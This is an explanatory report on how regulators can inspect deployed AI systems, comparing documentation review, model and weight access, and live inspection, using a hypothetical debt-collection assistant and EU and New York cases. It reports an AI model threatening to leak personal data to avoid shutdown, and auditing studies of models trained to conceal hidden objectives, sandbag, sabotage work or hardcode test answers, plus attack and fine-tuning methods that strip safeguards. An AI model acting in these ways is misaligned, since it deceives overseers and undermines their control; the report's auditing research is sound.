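# What regulators can learn by inspecting a deployed AI system in its operating environment

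## What does it mean to inspect an AI system in use?

A bank's customer service chatbot combines a trained model with a lot of ordinary software, data and human work. To check whether it behaves as it should, a regulator can read the company's papers about it, test the model, or examine the product while people are using it. Most published methods concern the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. Their own search of 4,259 documents, gathered in 2024, found 58 on how the parts of an AI system fit together. About two-thirds of those proposed their own method instead of applying an existing one.

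An AI model is the trained network, stored as numbers called weights, that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model together with its instructions, tools, data sources, filters and interface. A deployment is that system in real use, with its settings, its users and the staff around it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, makes a similar distinction in a scheme that helps firms try out AI in live markets. Towers (2026) explains in *AI Live Testing* that the FCA counts human oversight and the controls on inputs and outputs as parts of the system, because it thinks people can judge the risks only in the context of a specific use.

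### The layers of a deployed system

A hypothetical example illustrates the layers. A consumer lender uses a chat assistant to deal with customers who have fallen behind on repayments. It bought access to the model from an AI company and built the rest of the system itself. The lender's policy is to offer a payment pause and a talk with a specially trained staff member to any customer who shows signs of vulnerability, such as illness, bereavement or acute distress. The assistant makes that offer in short conversations, but late in long ones it stops doing so and continues negotiating. The use is plausible, since the FCA lists debt resolution among the applications that firms are testing in its scheme.

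The lender never holds the model's weights, the central part of the system. Its software sends text to the AI company's computers through an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests between programs, and gets text back. The model can therefore change while everything on the lender's side stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of how long fairness audits of bought-in language models stay valid, found that a model had changed while its name stayed the same, though the data could not show why. An organisation that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines avoids this problem because it decides when to replace the weights.

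The next component is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any customer's message. The lender's engineers wrote it, and it includes the rule about vulnerable customers. Tools let the model act as well as write, such as by looking up a balance, setting up a repayment plan or passing the customer to a person. Permissions determine which tools the model may use alone and which need a human's approval. Retrieved data is what the software fetches and adds to the model's input for each case, here the account history and the current hardship policy. If someone leaves last year's policy in the folder, the model will give outdated answers even if the model itself is sound.

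Memory is the information the system carries forward. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act for their users, divides it into a short-term context and longer-term stores. The short-term context matters for the lender because models accept a limited amount of text, so the software around them may shorten or drop early messages as a conversation grows. By the fortieth message, the input may no longer include a bereavement the customer mentioned in the second. Filters check the model's input and output, and block or replace some of it. The AI company and the lender may each run their own filters.

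The interface is the chat window, phone line or app through which customers use the system, and it can change the answers they get. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the same account of someone hurt in a quarrel. When they typed it into the ordinary app, every model advised medical care in all 30 of its replies. When they played it to the voice interface, the models gave that advice in between 10 and 25 of 30 replies, depending on the model. The study was small and used a single scenario, but the drop occurred in all four models.

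People are the outermost layer. Customers decide how long a conversation runs and how openly they describe their troubles. Staff take over the cases that the assistant passes to them, read some of the others if they have time, and may or may not have the authority to overrule the assistant. Davis and colleagues describe the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as a failure where people and software meet. The control software changed without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in how to counter its errors.

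Outsiders can measure the combined effect of the layers between a model and its customers even when they cannot see those layers. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical test questions to the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the public chat websites. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points worse on the website. The accuracy gap remained when the researchers added to their API requests whatever versions of the chat products' system prompts had circulated publicly. Differences in the models' weights may still explain some of the gap, because the researchers could not confirm that both routes led to the same version of each model.

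### Who holds which layer

The AI company in the example is the provider, the organisation that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Often another company sits between them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the EU's AI Act distinguishes the company that makes a general-purpose model from the company that builds a product on it. If the lender had bought a finished debt-collection assistant from a software vendor, the vendor might hold the system prompt and the tool settings, and the lender might never have seen either.

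The provider has the weights, its own filters and most of the technical expertise. The lender has the system prompt, the tools, the customer data, the staff and the usage records (production logs), which store the inputs, outputs, actions and staff decisions from real operation. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed scheme for dividing accountability, argues that accountability usually fails at the boundary between the model and everything built on it, because the deployer's authority ends there.

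Developers and deployers each lack information that the other holds. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a model provider cannot fully foresee risks that arise only when its model is combined with particular tools in a particular setting. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, add that developers do not know how others use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. The law often prevents the deployer from doing so without consent, because activity logs can contain personal data. An inspector who visits only one company may therefore get only part of the information. Davis and colleagues mention an audit of AI development at the drug maker AstraZeneca, where reliance on models and training data from outside partners limited what the auditors, and AstraZeneca itself,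 could check. The problem is smaller when one company both develops and deploys the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

### Documents, model access and live inspection

Documentation review means judging a system from the organisation's written answers and documents, including policies, risk assessments, test reports, and the model cards in which providers summarise what a model can do. These documents are the best source for what a company meant its system to do, but they are weaker on what happened afterwards. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of AI companions that supposedly build up memories of their users, notes that the standard forms of documentation have no place to record whether the claimed memory mechanism ran.

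Model access is the ability to test a model directly, from sending it queries up to holding its weights. Live inspection means examining a deployed system where it operates, and it takes four forms. On a visit, staff operate the system in front of the inspector, who can ask them to open a setting or repeat a step. With remote access, the inspector works in the running system from elsewhere. Examining usage records shows what the system and the staff did before the inspection. In unannounced testing, the inspector uses the system as an ordinary customer would, without anyone at the firm knowing.

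What a regulator learns depends heavily on who picks the evidence. The firm can usually prepare for a visit, and it decides who operates the system. Usage records are harder to stage, but they contain only what someone chose to store. An unannounced tester sees the complete product as a customer would, but none of its internal workings. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) says that regulators can usually review documentation or logs, while outside researchers can usually probe inputs and outputs. No single group has a complete view. The law determines which of the four forms of inspection a given regulator may use.

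Interviews can count as either document review or live inspection. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes questioning everyone with a part in a system, from managers to the people it affects, alongside a study of the data and models, because a sound process and a good outcome are each incomplete evidence of quality. Written replies to such questions belong with the documents. Putting the same questions to a member of staff who has the system open is part of a visit, and the inspector can check the answers on the spot. In the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, the firm tests its own system, and the FCA may ask to see the monitoring data. This is not live inspection, despite the scheme's name. The *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* describe the scheme as exploratory and leave auditing outside its scope.

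An older scheme classifies audits by what they examine rather than by where the evidence comes from. *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposed separate audits of a provider's governance, of the model, and of the applications built on it, and argued that these give assurance only when someone coordinates them. The debt-collection case, discussed later, supports this argument.

### Alignment failures, breakdowns and unlawful data use

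An alignment-relevant failure is behaviour that departs from what developers, operators or users intended, or that weakens human oversight. As an example, Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a goal to pursue in a simulated firm. Claude found in the firm's emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. It had understood its task well enough but chose the wrong means.

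Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of AI systems into categories, three of which help to define the scope of inspection: whether the system still works as intended, whether it delivers a steady service, and whether it complies with the law. If the lender's chat window goes down for an afternoon, the service has failed. If the lender keeps customers' remarks about their health for longer than data protection law allows, the use is unlawful even though every part of the system works as its owners intended.

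Real cases can fall into more than one category. The vanishing offer of help is alignment-relevant because it departs from the lender's policy. A software fault that cuts off early messages might be the cause, and the result might well breach the rules on fair treatment of borrowers. The case is harder if managers had quietly told the engineers to favour repayment over payment pauses. The operator would then be getting what it wanted, and only the customers, and perhaps the provider, could justifiably say that the assistant had departed from their intentions. An inspector who sees only the missing offer cannot tell these possibilities apart without evidence of what people intended, most of which is in documents.

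### The debt-collection assistant under each method

Two studies give good reason to think that a fault like the lender's could occur. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with mental health support workers on scripted conversations in which a user asks for everyday help and reveals five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The signs appeared either together in the 21st message or one at a time over the conversation. GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the signs came together and 3% when they were spread out. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 97% and 87%. Both versions of the conversations were equally long, so the difference reflects the spreading of the signs rather than length, though Peart and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards can become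 less reliable as a conversation grows. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which tested models on simulated children, likewise found that the quality of replies often fell over repeated questions, even where single answers had scored well. Peart and colleagues tested models without system prompts, filters or memory, so their results don't show how a lender's finished product would perform.

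Suppose the regulator begins with the documents. The policy on vulnerable customers is clear, the system prompt repeats it, and a pre-launch test report shows that the assistant passed nearly every time. A careful reader might notice that all the test conversations were short, or that a technical note mentions that the system trims older messages. Either detail would be a reason to ask more questions, but would not show that any customer had gone without help.

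If the fault lies in the bought-in model, testing that model could expose it, provided the testers write long conversations with scattered signs of distress. But if the lender's software is discarding the early messages, these tests will miss the fault, because they give the model the whole conversation. Testing the model alone may also reveal a weakness that the lender's instructions and filters already make up for.

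An inspector could easily miss the fault during a visit. If the inspector asks for a demonstration, staff will probably type a few messages as a distressed customer, and the assistant will offer help. The specialist team is best placed to notice missed cases, but it sees only the customers whom the assistant hands over, so its members may sincerely believe that all is well. The inspector might learn more by asking how anyone would find out about a missed case than by watching repeated demonstrations.

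Remote access is well suited to finding the cause of a problem. With a test account, the inspector can continue a conversation for forty messages and mention the bereavement early in one run and late in another. If the access is deep enough, the inspector can also read the exact text that the lender's software sent to the model each time. A test account cannot show the scale of the problem, because it involves no real customers.

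The inspector can use the usage records to estimate how common the problem is, by sorting past conversations by length and comparing how often vulnerable customers got the offer. The comparison can mislead, because people who talk for longer may have different troubles from people who finish quickly. A search for words such as "bereavement" will miss the customer who mentioned poor sleep at one point and a missed meal at another, so somebody has to read a sample in full. The records may also lack the trimmed version of the conversation that the model received, in which case they would show that the offers stopped but not why.

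An unannounced tester would encounter the fault just as a customer does, but would first have to obtain a loan account in arrears, which is awkward, and then keep talking long enough for the fault to appear. One such conversation would prove that the assistant can fail, but estimating how often it fails would take many.

Who can fix a fault also depends on where it is. If the lender's software is dropping messages, the lender can fix it. If the weakness is in the model, the lender cannot retrain it, and other firms that bought the same model may well have the same problem. According to LAAF, a deployer in that position can only choose another model, rely on its contract, or rely on any duties that regulation places on the provider.

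## What can a regulator learn from documents, and where do they fall short?

The lender's documents can show what the lender intended and who was responsible for what. The contract with the AI company may settle who has to fix which faults. If managers did tell the engineers to favour repayment, an email or a change request may record it, with a name and a date. An inspector might learn none of this from a week of watching the assistant at work.

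### Purpose, known risks and who decided

Data protection law makes organisations write down much of what a regulator wants to know. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation planning a high-risk use of personal data must assess the likely effect on the people concerned. If its legal ground is its own "legitimate interests", as is often the case when AI developers use personal data for training, it also assesses whether the use is necessary and weighs those interests against people's rights. A regulator can see from the two assessments which risks the organisation foresaw and why it thought them acceptable.

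Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has read many such documents because it is the lead EU data protection regulator for many of the technology companies with European headquarters in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is separate from the DPC's formal inquiries, and companies take part voluntarily. The DPC aims to influence a product's design before the product handles anyone's data.

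The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) describes assessing thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments and compliance papers. Over five years it dealt with about 180 AI products and services, from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, and the number of AI cases rose significantly as generative AI spread. Most cases ended in recommendations. The DPC credits the process with significant improvements, including better protection of children and less collection of unnecessary data, but the only evidence for this is its own account. Its work has since moved on to AI agents (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026).

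The most common problem was transparency, meaning what companies tell people about the use of their data. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that it came up in 72% of the supervision function's decisions. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as stopping fraudsters from learning how a detection system works. The DPC also warned companies against relying on notices that are hard to find, do not address users, or belong to features people never open. Such a notice can look fine in a file, but the regulator has to look at the interface, or at least at screenshots of it, to judge whether a customer would ever come across the notice.

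### Requests with legal force

A voluntary method works only as far as companies cooperate. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, faced this problem before it had enforcement powers. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported an official's complaint that larger providers hesitated to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

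The best account of how the AI Office's requests looked to recipients is *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. It describes letters headed "Simple request for information" that were more demanding than the heading implied. The AI Office expected providers to have already worked out whether their models counted as general-purpose and whether they posed "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. It also expected them to have drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's code of practice or found another way to meet its terms. It asked providers of systemic-risk models further questions about their additional duties.

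Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, outlined those questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright law. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office also found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about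 that summer's agent incidents insufficient.

The question about monitoring comes closest to live inspection. A provider can answer it by describing its filters, its review team and the kinds of use that trigger an alert. The AI Office can then judge whether the provider has a monitoring arrangement and whether it is sensible, but not how much misuse the monitors missed last month. This power also doesn't cover the lender in the earlier example, because the European Commission's *Article 91* applies to requests to providers of general-purpose models, and the lender only bought access to one.

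### Testing an argument on paper

A careful reader can check, without running the system, whether the evidence in a document supports its conclusion. In May 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published such a check of part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

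METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. AI research served as an early proxy for other fields, so if the model could not automate that research, the risk in other fields was low too. The claim about entry-level work rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy.

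METR thought the survey far too weak for this. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. The wording also favoured reassuring answers, with one table asking about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 employees had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to believe that these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it had received only summaries.

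The report's reasoning was also incomplete because it ruled out only the full automation of research. AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for instance by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. METR also wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early warning for fields such as biology, though it thought the idea was probably right.

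Yet METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use that had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating research in a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if the risk report had been its only evidence. METR could find a weak argument by reading the report, but it needed evidence from testing and use to decide whether the conclusion was true.

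METR also had far more to read than the public. Anthropic gave it an internal review of the risk report, some results from the company's monitoring for signs that AI research was accelerating, the survey questions, and details of the follow-up. METR could also draw on material from an earlier review of another Anthropic report, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In correspondence, Anthropic added an analysis of how its staff used the model, benchmark results, and examples of the model's mistakes.

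The extra material exposed an error in the published report. Anthropic had written that none of the survey's 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but the correspondence showed that one of them had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR raised this objection in its review, then dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. Someone with only the published report would have been unlikely to spot the error.

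METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. A regulator with powers like the AI Office's does not have to negotiate for permission this way.

### Two readings of the same 32 audits

METR's reviewers were specialists who had weeks to review one section of one report. New York City's experience with document review is less encouraging. Its Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or assess staff for promotion. Each year they must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing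 the law on 5 July 2023.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an assessment of the first two years of Local Law 144 enforcement. DCWP had reviewed the posted bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

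Both teams judged the same posted audits, so most of the gap must come from how they read them. The Comptroller blamed procedure, because DCWP's staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help. But DCWP declined to fully investigate the 17 potential violations, so nobody knows how many would have been confirmed.

Neither review covered employers that posted nothing. Cunningham and Witt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the law often relies on employers to identify themselves as covered. Complaints from candidates might have identified these employers, but when the auditors made test complaints through the city's public helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer. The city has a similar gap in what it knows about its own software.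 A later state audit, covered in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), found that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to interview people and have employers demonstrate their tools, which would move it partway from document review to live inspection.

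### Where the description and the deployment part

Even a perfect reading of the 32 audits would not have shown how recruiters use a tool's scores, which determines whether the law applies. DLA Piper explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer may write in good faith that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many, but a recruiter with 400 applications to sort in an afternoon may open only the top 20. The employer then believes that the law does not apply, so there is no bias audit to read.

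A demonstration might not settle this either, because a recruiter with an inspector in the room will probably read more applications than usual. Usage records would be better evidence if they showed how often recruiters opened the applications of candidates the tool had ranked low, or chose those candidates.

Descriptions also go out of date. The lender's risk assessment may have been accurate when someone signed it. Since then, the AI company may have changed the model without changing its name, or an engineer may have shortened the assistant's memory to save money. Neither change would automatically update the assessment. A regulator should ask for a history of changes, but it will contain only the changes that somebody logged.

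### Why regulators start with paper anyway

The main argument for relying on documents is that regulators have few staff and many AI systems to oversee. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for enforcement and called for at least 160 people to work on general-purpose models by 2030. Yet the Office could put copyright questions to more than 30 companies at once, and visiting them all would have taken far longer. William Fry's *A Record Breaking Year* reports that the Irish regulator handled 1,222 supervision cases in 2025 on all subjects, not only AI. Where it can, the AI Office prefers the even lighter method of technical discussions with providers, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice".

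Regulators can also review documents before a product exists, whereas usage records become available only after people have used it. When the Irish regulator objects to a design before launch, the company can change it before anyone is harmed. If a mistake is plain from the design, such as collecting children's data without good reason, it would be unreasonable to wait and observe it in operation.

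A formal request under Article 91 must state the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company may let its lawyers reply, but it remains fully responsible for what they write. If it fails to answer, the Commission can send a further request, and after that the company risks a fine. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine under these powers at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine gives a company good reason to check its facts before it replies. The reply also ties specific claims to a date, which makes them easier to test later.

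How well the threat works depends on how likely someone is to find the false statement. METR found the miscounted survey answer because it could question Anthropic about the material behind the report. In New York, DCWP had the public documents and the power to impose penalties, but it found one problem where the auditors found 17. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. An engineer who knows that the monitoring described in a company's reply was switched off can now report it to the Office.

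## What does access to the model and its weights add?

If a provider says its model refuses to help with fraud, a regulator can check that claim by sending the model messages, and can check it more thoroughly by looking inside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes three levels of access from software and security testing (black-box, grey-box and white-box) and adds a category for the material around the model. Later work on AI audits uses the same scheme.

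### From queries to weights

With black-box access, an examiner can send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to run a standard set of test questions, try to provoke bad behaviour by hand, or use software to reword a request many times and keep the versions that work. These tests can prove that a failure exists but not that there is none, because nobody can try every possible input. For example, an examiner who never types the phrase that triggers a hidden response will miss that response.

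Some methods need only a record of a system's inputs and outputs. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to estimate which details of a case best predict the system's decision. A regulator could apply this method to a firm's old files without querying the model, but a detail that predicts a decision may not have caused it.

Grey-box access shows part of the model's internal workings. A language model writes by scoring every possible next word and then picking one, usually one of the highest-scoring. A black-box examiner sees only the word it picked. An examiner who also sees the scores can tell when a harmful answer scored just below the one the model gave, and can use changes in the scores to guide a search for bad behaviour.

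White-box access lets an examiner see the whole model, including its weights and its internal activity as it processes a text, and retrain it. The examiner can search more efficiently for inputs that trigger bad behaviour by calculating how each small change to the input would alter the output. Attacks that researchers developed this way on freely available models also succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret. Examiners can also disturb the model's internal activity directly, which can expose faults that are hard to find by changing the input.

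Reading a model's internal activity can provide evidence that the model lacks a fault, which is hard to get from queries alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If a user mentions being conservative or liberal, and a classifier cannot tell which from the model's internal activity, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. In the lender's case, an examiner might check whether the model's internal activity reflects a customer's distress even when the model offers no help. A model that fails to detect the distress needs a different repair from one that detects it and keeps negotiating. The methods for such checks are still imperfect.

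Developers train their models to withhold harmful help, but retraining on a small number of new examples can undo most of that training. An examiner can therefore retrain a copy of the model to find out which dangerous abilities it still has. This test matters most if somebody might steal the weights or if customers are allowed to retrain the model.

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to the material surrounding a model, including training data, source code, documentation, the developer's test results and deployment details. This material helps an examiner trace a fault to its origin. For instance, researchers who searched widely used training sets found child abuse material that others had overlooked.

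Examiners also need time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. Evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often get only black-box access and that developers decide who gets more, although government institutes in the US and UK have had deeper access in some pre-release tests.

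*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that this access carries fewer risks than deeper access and that its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Black-box results reflect that behavior only if the examiner queries the system that customers use, because Wang and colleagues found differences between the API and the public chat websites.

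### The search for a planted objective

Researchers use auditing games to study which kinds of access help. One group plants a fault in a model, and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the fault was a hidden objective. Developers often train a language model to give answers that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. Marks and colleagues invented 52 preferences and taught their model that reward models have them. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it was unsuitable. The model learned to cater to these preferences, and further training taught it to conceal this.

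*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model and three found the objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools were decisive, because auditors vary in skill and none can repeat the exercise without already knowing the answer.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic avoided this problem by having AI agents play the game, since they can start afresh any number of times. A single agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity solved the game 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The data search and the tools for interpreting internal activity were key to solving the game. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the figures may be too high.

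*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the model from a freely available one and found that questioning alone worked poorly. An automated questioner could get the model to reveal its objective before the training in concealment, but almost never afterwards, even when the questioner had been given the objective. The researchers did find a pattern of activity inside the model that appeared whenever it catered to a supposed preference, for instance by recommending a film unasked or adding needless decimal places. But the pattern also responded to chemistry terms, and a team that didn't already know what to look for, as the researchers did, might not have recognised its meaning.

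Without any special access, a customer could have noticed the odd habits, such as the film recommendations, and a regulator could have objected to them. Access to the model's internals added evidence that seemingly unrelated habits had a common source.

*Diff Mining* (2026) found traces of the same objective with grey-box access, by comparing next-word scores to see what extra training had changed. "Chocolate" stood out, as did "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the planted preferences. The researchers used Spanish or multilingual text to bring out a preference for colour words in Spanish answers, so an examiner with the right access would still have had to think of trying Spanish.

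### Does deeper access find more?

AuditBench repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to one country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could name ten suspicions per run. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool raised this to 58% using black-box access. With this tool, a helper model wrote many different openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered internal activity did less well than this, and on the models with the strongest training in concealment they did slightly worse than ordinary chat.

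The internal evidence was often there, but the agent failed to use it. One of the models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. A tool picked up internal activity related to the format of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Internal evidence did help in another case. The agent detected one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in 8 with a tool that broke the internal activity into recognisable concepts. Two of the best black-box tools reached 15.

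Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as their investigator, and they expect that better agents may narrow the gap between finding evidence and understanding it. None of their tools searched the training data, although doing so had been very useful in Anthropic's experiment. Their best black-box tools also require control over the exact text that enters the model, which customers of a finished chat product don't have. AuditBench therefore gives regulators no reason to settle for the public website, but it is a good argument against assuming that a copy of the weights will reveal a fault by itself.

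Retraining was the most useful tool in a game about sandbagging, where a model hides an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners examined five models, two of which other researchers had trained to underperform. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and read their internal activity, but could not retrain them. It judged one model correctly, missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly suspected all three harmless models. With retraining, it judged two of the five correctly. Training on a single worked answer restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, but sometimes improved the harmless models too. A regulator could use this method to learn what a model can do, but an improvement after retraining would not prove that the model had hidden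 anything. The other researchers had built these models to defeat the examiners, so accidental faults may be easier to find.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. A researcher working with an automated auditor distinguished all three from two harmless models within two hours. The automated auditor's summary flagged only one of the three, because the evidence from individual conversations got lost among some 2,100 transcripts. The three models misbehaved mainly on Anthropic's internal tasks and similar coding work, and looked much like the harmless models on most other tests. Anthropic knows what its internal tasks look like, but a regulator testing the model behind a lender's assistant would first have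 to find out what the lender's conversations look like.

### What the weights leave out

A complete copy of the model in the lender's assistant does not contain the system prompt. A regulator who tests only the copy may therefore never see it offer a payment pause, because nothing has instructed it to. Charnock and colleagues also point out that an evaluator who has not read the system prompt may be unable to tell whether a model fails to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge or because the prompt forbids an answer.

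The weights do not include the tools or the permissions either. An examiner can learn from the weights that the model tends to write a request for a new repayment plan in certain situations, but not whether the lender's software carries out that request at once or waits for staff approval. That depends on the software's settings. The weights also lack the hardship policy and account history, so an examiner who tests the model with this year's policy will get sound answers even if the deployed model is still answering customers from last year's.

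Memory is the most important thing missing from the weights in the case of the vanishing offer of help, because the program that shortens long conversations runs outside the model. Charnock and colleagues place the design of the software around the model among the most sensitive details a company might share with an evaluator, because it can greatly affect performance even when the model stays the same. The settings that control how the model chooses among the words it has scored are also separate from the weights, and they can make the same model more or less predictable.

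Filters are often models with their own weights. An evaluator who tests the main model without its filters may report a harmful answer that no customer would receive. A filter can also cause harm that the main model would have avoided, such as by blocking a customer's message about suicide before the model can respond. Evaluators therefore need to test the model and its filters separately and together.

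The weights contain no information about the interface or the people around the system. A regulator cannot learn from a copy of the model that customers overlook the button for reaching a human, or that the specialist team has a three-week backlog. The regulator also cannot confirm from the copy alone that customers are using the same version.

Testing the model has one large advantage over inspecting deployments one at a time. A regulator who finds a weakness can warn every lender, clinic and helpline that has bought the model, and ask the provider to fix it.

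### The EU's power to test models

European law no longer lets developers decide whether to grant this access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate EU-wide systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In both cases it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and a provider that refuses access risks a fine. The information requests of August 2026 could therefore lead to evaluations if the answers are inadequate.

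Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, this can include model weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and for more. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot formally comply while answering test queries very slowly.

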